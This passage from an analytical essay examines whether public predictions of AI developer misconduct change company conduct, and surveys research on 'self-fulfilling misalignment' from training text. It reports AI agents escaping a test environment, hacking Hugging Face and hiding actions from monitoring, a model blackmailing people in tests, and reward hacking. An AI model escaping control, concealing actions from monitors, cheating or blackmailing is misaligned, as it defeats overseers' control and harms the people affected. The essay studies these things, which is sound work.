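The stakes are also much larger for AI developers. A bribe in the Lagos game gained the player $3.50, more than a day's pay at the minimum wage, while releasing a leading AI model a few months early could be worth many millions. A sense that everyone misbehaves might change a close decision, but it is unlikely to outweigh that much money or a serious fear of catastrophe. However, researchers usually showed people one message and measured its effect within the same interview. Staff at AI companies encounter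 predictions for years, and no experiment of this kind shows whether the effects build up or people stop noticing.

Legal duties give companies reasons not to follow a bad example. A lawyer who reviews a release will ask whether it breaks a contract or misleads customers, and "our competitors will do it too" is a poor defence. But norms can influence even illegal acts, such as stealing petrified wood and bribing the police. Where the law requires only reasonable care, courts can treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable. A company that knows its rivals have lowered their standards may then feel legally safer lowering its own, although a forecast that they will do so isn't evidence of usual practice.

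Perhaps the most important difference is how much the audience already knows. Visitors to the Petrified Forest did not know how many others had taken wood, whereas a developer's staff can see how it treats its commitments. Suppose an engineer has seen her employer keep 18 of 20 safety promises, and she gives an article predicting misconduct the same weight as two more broken promises. Her estimate of the chance that the company will break its next promise rises from 10% to 18%. A recruit who has seen only one promise, which the company kept, and who gives the article the same weight would go from 0% to 67%.

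The engineer learns much less about other companies from her experience. A descriptive norm is a belief about what people in one's position generally do, and for her those people include engineers at rival developers, whose unreleased models and internal arguments she never sees. She may therefore come to believe that everyone else misbehaves, even if her own company's record keeps her from believing that it will.

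## Warnings that prevent what they predict

An engineer who reads an article predicting that AI companies will cut corners can also use it to argue against doing so. She can bring it to the meeting that sets the release date and ask what the company will say when a journalist asks for the test results. Her managers may have ignored the same objection a week earlier, but journalists, regulators and customers have now read the article too and know what to ask for.

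The attention that a public warning draws to an AI developer makes misconduct harder to hide. The company may also commit itself to restrictions to prove the forecaster wrong, for instance by giving outside evaluators access and letting them publish what they find. Both the attention and the commitment make the prediction less likely to come true, provided the company has enough to lose.

### The price of discovery

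Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would gain $50 million by skipping its tests and releasing a model early. If anyone finds out, fines, lost contracts and a forced delay will cost it $200 million. Let p be the chance that somebody finds out. Skipping the tests pays only if

200p < 50

so the developer should do the tests if p is above 25%. In general, the critical chance of discovery is the gain from haste divided by the loss on discovery.

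Suppose a developer would save $50 million by skipping tests but lose $200 million if it were caught. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the expected loss is $40 million, so the developer is $10 million better off on average if it skips the tests. A prominent prediction that it will skip them may lead a regulator to request the results and a reporter to call former employees. If the chance of being caught then rises to 30%, the expected loss is $60 million, and the developer does better to finish the tests.

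The same article could raise the gain from haste by convincing the developer that its rivals won't wait. If the gain rises to $70 million, the chance of discovery must exceed 35% to deter the developer, so a 30% chance is no longer enough. With these figures, each percentage point added to the chance of discovery offsets $2 million of extra gain.

The risk of discovery is unlikely to deter a developer if the penalty is small. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack one of 80 known incidents. He is seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which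 could not offset a $50 million gain even if discovery were certain. But Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*), which would take away the gain itself.

Warnings may also increase the penalty, because a company that has heard about a danger can't easily claim that nobody foresaw it. Bonta noted that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's warnings concerned attacks, not misconduct, but a prosecutor could plausibly use a critic's prediction of misconduct in the same way if the company had read it.

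### Companies that received bad grades

The best evidence that public criticism improves companies' conduct comes from environmental ratings. KLD Research & Analytics rated companies for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) predicted that poor ratings would prompt companies to improve, especially where improvement was cheap or would bring large benefits. They used KLD's expansion of its ratings as a natural experiment, because the companies had not chosen when KLD would start rating them. An earlier version of the paper, *Shamed and Able*, covered more than 650 American companies.

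Companies with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none, according to Chicago Booth Review's *One Way to Tame Polluters* (2015). The companies that could improve cheaply improved most. They correspond to the companies with a small gain from misbehaving in the calculation above. If AI developers react similarly, a prediction of misconduct is more likely to get a developer to publish an overdue safety report than to delay an important model by six months.

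Ratings can also affect a company through its peers. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied what companies did when KLD rated more of the firms around them. Their emissions often fell, but this depended on whether the company itself was rated, whether its rating was good or bad, and often on competition and regulation in its industry. Sharkey and Bromley thought the effect might extend to unrated companies. A warning about one AI developer could likewise make another more careful, although the Volkswagen scandal shows that the other could also just lose customers.

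Praise, by contrast, may make companies behave worse. A study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, found that companies with favourable ratings let their performance slip afterwards, according to the researchers' summary, *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). This casts doubt on the idea that predicting developers will be careful makes them careful. It also fits the audit example, in which very high trust weakened a company's incentive to earn it.

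Investors give companies one reason to care about how they are ranked. *Environmental Disclosure* examined Newsweek's 2009 ranking of the 500 largest American companies by their environmental records. After the magazine published it, shares in the top 100 earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what market movements would explain) 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points higher than shares in the other 400. For a company worth $1 trillion, that difference would be $6 billion to $10 billion, far more than most safety tests cost. But these figures measure investors' reactions, and a company might respond to a ranking by improving its publicity rather than its conduct.

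Stronger pressure produces changes that are easier to verify. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2019) found that plants reduced their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions after environmental activist investors targeted their owners. The companies had spent more on pollution-control equipment, and the researchers ruled out lower production and biased reporting as explanations. These activists owned shares and made specific demands, whereas a journalist who predicts misconduct has no shareholder vote.

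None of these studies is about predictions. The raters judged past conduct and could rate the company again later. A factory's emissions are also much easier to measure than a developer's care, so an AI company has more room to improve its image without improving its conduct. The AI Safety Index is the closest equivalent in AI, but its panel has to rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

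Publicity can also shift bad conduct instead of reducing it. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton compared public criticism of human rights abuses in 145 countries with their governments' later records, using data from 1975 to 2000. Criticised governments often reduced some abuses but continued or increased others. AI companies are very different from governments that torture people, but a developer could respond in a similar way. If critics watch its public releases, it can take more risks with the models it trains and uses internally. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing.

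### A breach, a letter and a resignation

The events of 2026 show how hard it is to credit a warning with preventing anything. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a breach involving AI agents. According to Connor Martin in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the agents had organised themselves to escape from a closed environment, cheat on their assigned tasks and conceal what they were doing. OpenAI let researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records for a total of six days on site, and they published their findings in August.

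On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, AI researchers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,000 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta (Thompson, 2026, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*). They warned that development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, described the letter as a petition for the US government to pace AI development. She counted 1,386 signatures in the end and guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading developers.

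Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention, and his resignation post had more than 100 million views within a day. He had worked on training new models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he left before his stock options vested, as Kim wrote in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct.

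Four days later, Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow improvement of the most advanced models. He also committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Within 24 hours, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with his call for restraint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators and give them "employee-like access".

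Not all of these warnings predicted misconduct. The letter concerned a technical danger, and Coxon mainly accused the companies of already behaving irresponsibly. But anyone who believed him would also expect the behaviour to continue unless somebody intervened, so the responses still give some idea of how a developer reacts when insiders publicly say they can't trust it.

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Eight days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI authorised. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary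 agreement with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Whether the companies kept their pledges

| Date | Pledge or action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to embed independent evaluators | METR has employee-like access and will publish its assessments |
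| 12 September | Altman promises evaluators "employee-like access" | OpenAI has agreed terms with four organisations, but with narrower access |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | The first deadlines are on 31 December |

Anthropic moved faster on evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, which probably made the pledge easier to keep.

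OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the day Bonta sued. It offered METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models, access to some of its internal models, code, training data and monitoring records. But this was much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

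Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, under terms that limit what it can learn and publish. OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak to freely. If other employees approach the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

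Apollo has the right to explain these limits publicly. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens Apollo's conclusions. This makes the promise more useful than one a company checks itself, because hiding evidence also has consequences for the company.

The other arrangements vary. Transluce has six weeks on site. METR may set its own priorities within one large training run, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In September, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says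 evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, as Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought it plausibly satisfied OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, but not Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards yet existed for such evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. On the evidence available in early December, OpenAI had not yet fulfilled Altman's pledge. This failure would become a clear case of developer misconduct if OpenAI stopped at the narrower programme, knowing that it had promised more.

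It is too early to judge the accord. On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their boards' independent committees would "aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. These commitments are voluntary, but the specific dates at least make it easy for journalists to notice if a company misses one.

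OpenAI's training pause lasted 11 days. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

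Meanwhile, raising concerns at OpenAI may have become harder. At the start of October, it dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information.

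In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang wrote that she thought the message to remaining staff was that they could be next. Colleagues may become more cautious even if they don't know which account is true. As a result, the chance of discovering misconduct can fall even as public attention grows. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a breach of policy and staff independently have a 15% chance of reporting it. The total chance of discovery is 32%. If greater scrutiny raises the outsiders' chance to 25% but fear lowers the staff's chance to 5%, the total falls to about 29%.

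### Separating the warnings from the breach

OpenAI paused in September after a new security incident and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Public warnings aren't needed to explain either decision. Bonta's suit also came from the breach, although he might have had less support for it if the public had been less alarmed.

If the warnings had an effect, the pledges of 12 September are the most likely example. In the seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, none of these companies promised to embed evaluators. Within days of Coxon's posts, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies he had accused, both did.

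But other things had happened in those weeks. METR and Redwood had published the details of the breach only in late August. Martin put the breach first among the causes of the change in public opinion, and also mentioned an Anthropic report on users who had tried to use its models for research that could help them build biological weapons. In June, before any of this, Anthropic had proposed a global suspension of the most advanced AI development. Amodei may have been ready to make his commitment anyway, in which case Coxon's resignation affected only when he announced it.

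The warnings were also partly a result of the breach, which contributed to Coxon's decision to resign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a pledge was 5% before the breach, 30% after the breach alone and 60% after the breach and the warnings. The warnings then added 30 percentage points, but someone who compared September with the period before July would see a rise of 55 points and could easily credit Coxon with all of it. The breach probably also made his warning more persuasive, so the same posts could have much less effect in a quieter year.

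### Whether the restraint was sincere

Many observers doubted that the companies meant what they said. Thompson pointed out that most people who sign letters about the dangers of AI then go back to building more powerful AI. He wrote that they sound as if they want somebody to force them to slow down, but their work suggests the opposite.

An editorial in Financial Express (2026) noted that the calls for restraint came as the AI race was becoming very expensive. The five largest cloud companies issued about $35 billion of debt a year between 2020 and 2024, $93 billion in 2025 and about $170 billion so far in 2026. A company struggling to pay for the race might welcome a respectable reason to slow down together with its rivals. The newspaper thought it premature to conclude that money explained the change of tone. The timing is weak evidence, particularly since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI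 is one of those five companies.

Other financial evidence makes it less likely that the warnings were meant to raise money soon. Shares in AI companies fell in the week after Amodei's essay, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. However, a reputation for responsibility might be worth the delay.

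The public-relations explanation fits OpenAI's programme better. A promise of "employee-like access" required nothing of OpenAI on the day Altman made it and won immediate approval, but the terms the company offered two months later fell short of it. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise". Even an insincere promise can restrain a company, however. Because Altman had used the phrase in public, journalists could compare it with the terms, and OpenAI had to respond. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributed the programme to political pressure, whereas Mowshowitz thought nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. If ITPro is right, the company's sincerity matters less than whether the pressure lasts.

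### Why a warning that works looks like a false alarm

A journalist whose warning works can look like an alarmist, because the disruption from preventing misconduct is easier to see than the benefit. OpenAI paused training for 11 days in September, but nobody can count the break-ins that its repairs prevented. The pause was unusual in having visible results, because OpenAI's tests found flaws that agents could have used to escape.

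The mistake is partly arithmetical. Suppose a reader is unsure whether to believe a forecaster who warns that developers will skip their tests. If the danger is real, developers skip their tests 60% of the time without a warning and 20% of the time after one. If the forecaster is exaggerating, they skip them 10% of the time with or without a warning. The forecaster issues a warning, and the developer runs its tests.

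If no misconduct follows a warning, that is very weak evidence that the forecaster was exaggerating, because this outcome had an 80% chance if the danger was real and a 90% chance if the forecaster was exaggerating. The reader's belief that the danger is real should fall only from 50% to 47%. A reader who forgets that the warning may have worked will replace the 80% with 40%, the chance of no misconduct if the warning had no effect, and lower that belief to 31%. After three warnings with the same result, the correct figure is 41%, but the forgetful reader has reached 8% and is likely to ignore the fourth warning. If regulators and staff also ignore it, the risk returns to 60%.

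A forecaster can also exploit this problem by excusing any failed prediction with the claim that the warning prevented the misconduct. That claim is credible only if somebody can identify a decision that the warning changed, and even then the company may deny the warning's influence.

On 8 October, Korbak wrote that he feared OpenAI would use the three dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The next day OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors (quoted in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*), and in November it named METR as one of them. Korbak's fear may have been unfounded, or his post may have made it too embarrassing for OpenAI to drop METR. He could also claim he was partly right, since METR got less than it had asked for. Drafts of METR's contract from before 8 October might show whether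 OpenAI had planned to pull back, but neither side has published them.

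## Predictions that AI systems learn from

A published prediction may also change how AI systems behave, even if nobody at a developer reads it. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of its training text, which includes science fiction about murderous computers, research papers on how AI might deceive people, and newspaper articles about both. If most of the AI systems in that text behave badly, a model later told to act as an AI assistant may behave badly too.

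Researchers use the term self-fulfilling misalignment for cases where training an AI system on predictions that AI will be misaligned makes it misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. This is misconduct by AI systems rather than by their developers, but it is the only effect of predictions about AI that researchers have tested with controlled experiments. They can train two copies of a model that differ only in their training data, but they can't run a comparable experiment on a company.

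In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the argument that predicting AI misbehaviour could help cause it. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he noticed that much of the misbehaviour researchers now observe closely matches earlier predictions online. The people who made those predictions may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the predictions may have helped cause the behaviour. Turner thought the mechanism in the last explanation was probably real but called the problem "pretty hypothetical" because there had been so little research.

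In one early example, while Anthropic was training Claude 4, the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research. Anthropic thought this probably happened because the training text included published transcripts from that research. But the transcripts were unusually specific, and a general forecast that AI will be deceptive gives a model much less to imitate.

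### Training models on good and bad examples

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled study of whether ordinary training text has this effect. They published it in January, and it appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, later that year. They trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The main models differed only in what they learned about AI:

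- One learned from ordinary web text.
- One learned from the same text with most discussion of AI removed, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents.
- One learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AI systems misbehave.
- One learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AI systems behave well.

Other language models wrote the invented documents, which included news articles, research papers and film plots. The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions about difficult situations, with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. That question was based on *AI 2027*, a scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

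The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether any effect spread to new situations. They also tested the models again after post-training, in which developers turn a text-predicting model into a helpful assistant. The table gives the share of misaligned choices and includes an extra model that received the bad examples only at the very end of its basic training.

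| Text about AI | Covered situations | New situations | Covered situations, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Bad examples at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |

(For the last column, the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

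The second row is the best evidence that real public writing matters, because the researchers removed text that people had published. Misaligned choices fell by 14 percentage points before post-training and were still 6 points lower afterward. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from predictions.

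The bad examples had a less predictable effect. Spread throughout training, they raised misaligned choices by only 6 points in situations the examples covered and had almost no effect in new ones. After post-training, the model trained this way made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggested that a model that has seen more misbehaviour may be easier to train out of it. When the bad examples came at the end, they raised misaligned choices more, and 9 points of the increase remained after post-training. Newspaper articles are probably closer to the first case, since they are scattered through the web text used in training. Developers choose the text for the final stage more carefully, so they could keep such examples out.

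Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect lasted. After identical post-training, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, the examples had to be fairly specific. In a separate test, stories such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion, helped much less than documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions.

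One per cent of the training text came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly five million newspaper articles of 800 words each. The influence of any single forecast on a model of this kind would be too small to detect.

The study has other limits, most of which Tice and colleagues acknowledged. Choosing between two written options is much simpler than carrying out a task. The researchers could afford only one training run for each condition, so some differences may be due to chance. Their models were far less capable than the leading ones, and their post-training left out reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts), which leading developers now use heavily.

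### Whether the effect survives further training

OpenAI tested that missing step in March 2026. Its report, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, was partly the work of Korbak and Balesni, two of the safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed. OpenAI started with a model that had completed its basic training and was about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents that Tice and colleagues had made, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

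On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the earlier study. The pattern didn't hold on tests that were less like the documents. In ordinary conversations, the models trained on good and bad documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad documents did better than the one trained on good documents. When the models had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their scores didn't differ significantly on average.

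OpenAI concluded that the effects of bad documents "tend to disappear" after training in reasoning. Its results also suggest that training on documents about misbehaviour can sometimes help, perhaps by making it easier for a model to learn what to avoid. But 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few, and adding them after the basic training may not have the same effect as including them from the start.

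Anthropic obtained more lasting results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in tests, such as one set in a fictional company whose engineer was having an affair. They trained models on stories about admirable AI characters and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. In the best case, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

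The two companies' results are compatible. OpenAI's later training rewarded correct answers to technical problems, whereas Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour. Anthropic's documents also explained why an AI should behave well, while OpenAI's mostly described what an AI had done. What a model learns from text may fade if later training is unrelated and last if later training encourages the same behaviour.

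Anthropic blamed Claude's blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The main evidence is that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it were relying on what it had learned about AI characters in general. But nobody trained a version of Claude without the text about evil AI to see whether the blackmail stopped. Training on stories about well-behaved AI could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it, and training on conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated it.

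The explanation is also convenient for a developer, because it puts the origin of the problem outside the company. But Kutasov and colleagues also blamed gaps in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not prepared the model to act on its own.

### Changing the training text instead of the debate

Critics have told the AI Futures Project that scenarios like *AI 2027* could cause the disasters they describe. In 2025, before Tice's or OpenAI's results appeared, the group replied that the effect was probably small. It argued that post-training influences a model's values far more than the text it first learned from does. For example, Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator, and it seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, although most people who write on the internet care less about them.

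The group also pointed to an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. Anthropic trained one model on invented documents that said Claude often did this, and another on documents that said it never did. The first model cheated more, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the difference.

Tice and colleagues' results support part of this argument. In their tests, the bad examples spread throughout training did no lasting harm, as the group would have expected. But good examples left a gap of about 25 points after identical post-training, which is hard to reconcile with the view that early text matters little. A developer's safety training can also miss some situations, as Anthropic's did, and early text may matter most in those.

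If the effect turns out to be serious, the AI Futures Project thinks developers should filter their training text, because nobody could stop the whole world from discussing AI risk. The group has an interest in this answer because it writes the scenarios in question, but the case for filtering doesn't depend on the group's motives. Developers control what their models learn from, and the millions of existing stories about dangerous AI would remain online even if people stopped writing new ones.

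According to Transformer, filtering problematic text out of training data works only if it catches about 90% of that text. Turner also suggested labelling stories as good or bad during training, so that a model can learn about bad behaviour without treating it as an example to follow. Adding good examples was the most effective method that Tice and colleagues tried. It lowered the models' average scores on seven tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points, though even that might deter a developer in a close race.

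Turner also wanted to change the training rather than the public discussion. When a reader urged him to say so explicitly, he first replied that whether people should have written such text was an empirical question, because public discussion would do some harm if the effect was strong and most developers ignored it. But he guessed that talking about the risks was worthwhile, and he added a note to his essay saying that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions. He doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of training tokens.

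Turner's condition makes developers' conduct relevant again. If a company believed that this text made its models dangerous and left it in the training data to save time, that would be misconduct, even if other people had written all of it.

### Text about developers

These experiments all varied what models learned about AI systems, whereas predictions of developer misconduct, such as the Axios headline about safety taking a back seat, are about companies. A model might learn from many such articles that developers break their promises, or that they deceive and exploit the models they train. It might then hide more from its developer, report the developer's misconduct more readily, or behave as before. A limited search found no experiments on this question.

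The closest study examines text about AI users. In *Social Priors* (October 2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson created four sets of documents from the same 1,625 everyday uses of AI. Most users wanted to help others in the first set, exploit others in the second, advance their own legitimate goals in the third, and simply finish a task in the fourth. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on each set.

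The copy that had learned about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. The researchers also had the copies play a trust game, in which a player with $10 decides how much to send to a partner. The partner receives three times that amount and may return some of it. When the partner had a long record of returning little, this copy sent an average of 8 cents to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so it distrusted people and was not just reluctant to take risks.

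When the partner had no record, however, the copy that had learned about exploitative users sent less than the one that had learned about helpful users, but more than the original model, which had neither kind of training. A second type of model didn't show all the same patterns. The researchers tested only simulated partners, so they don't know how the models would treat real users.

The result for users may not hold for developers, because the effects seem to depend on whom the text is about. Kumar and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AI, and it didn't acquire the same distrust of users. It agreed that users are exploitative only 7.8% of the time. In a simulated fishery, where five AI agents had to avoid exhausting a shared lake, 5 of the 15 groups that included this copy lasted the full year, compared with none of the 15 that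 included the copy trained on text about exploitative users.

Developers also relate to a model very differently from users, because they decide how to train it and can correct what it does. The documents about users changed the models' statements about AI companies too, but neither the trust games nor the fishery included a developer. The same method could test the question directly, using documents that differ only in whether developers keep their promises to the models they train.

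Such a test would have to measure what the models do as well as what they say about developers. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping this would stop later cheating from making them misaligned in other ways. The models described reward hacking favourably afterwards, but they still became broadly misaligned once reinforcement learning had taught them to cheat.

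## How the effect could be tested

The simplest test, checking whether developers that critics warn about misbehave more often than others, would give the wrong answer because critics predict misconduct where it already looks likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers are short of money and half are well funded. Without a warning, those short of money break their promises 60% of the time and the well-funded ones 10% of the time. A warning lowers those rates to 50% and 5%. But critics warn about 80% of the developers that are short of money and only 20% of the well-funded ones. The developers that critics warned about then break their promises 41% of the time and the rest 20% of the time, so warnings appear to double the rate of misconduct even though they lower it in both groups.

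Incidents can cause the opposite error. An incident such as the Hugging Face breach can prompt both warnings and repairs, so researchers may credit the warnings with repairs that the incident caused. Forecasts do respond to incidents. For *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security leaders, one of whom warned that safety would "likely continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development. The lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said that developers had lost control of their models in several incidents after the survey closed, and that she was sure these incidents would have influenced the results.

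A good test has to separate the reflexive effect from other causes that link predictions to misconduct. Financial pressure can lead to both. Incidents can prompt both predictions and reforms, and the reforms can then affect misconduct. The reflexive effect works only by changing what developers expect of their rivals, how likely they think discovery is, or what their staff think is normal. Simply comparing misconduct with and without predictions mixes all these influences together. Researchers could try to adjust for financial pressure, but outsiders can't measure how much of it a company's managers feel. Randomly choosing who reads a prediction solves the problem, because neither financial pressure nor incidents then determine who reads it.

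A randomized experiment can measure only the average effect of a warning across developers, not its effect on a particular company, because nobody sees what that company would have done without the warning.

### The nearest existing test

A brief search found no study that compared AI developers' conduct with and without a published prediction of misconduct. The closest is *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019). It followed up Gender Shades, an earlier audit of facial analysis software that had publicly named IBM, Microsoft and Face++ for products that made many more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people.

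Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies it named had released updates. Raji and Buolamwini found that these companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group.

The auditors reported faults they had measured and did not predict that the companies would leave them uncorrected. They also didn't choose the three companies at random, and they had no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can tell how much those two had improved without public criticism. Still, the study has a treatment, an outcome and a comparison group, which is more than most claims about predictions have. A forum thread called *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* collects several such claims without giving a comparison for any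 of them.

### Five designs

| Design | Treatment | Outcome | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race game | Players read a pessimistic or optimistic forecast of rivals' conduct | First choice of Safe or Unsafe | Players who read a neutral forecast | Low stakes, and players aren't companies |
| Staff survey | Developers' staff read a prediction of misconduct | The release decision they recommend | Staff who read a neutral article | Intentions may differ from conduct |
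| Randomised publication | A forecaster publishes some forecasts, chosen by lot | Whether the company keeps its promise | Forecasts that stay sealed until the deadline | Very few companies, which watch each other |
| Event study | A prominent prediction appears | Change in conduct soon afterwards | The earlier trend, or companies not named | Other events at the same time |
| Internal documents | Decision-makers learn of a prediction | Whether their plans or reasons change | Drafts from before the prediction | Incomplete and self-serving records |

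### A forecast before the race

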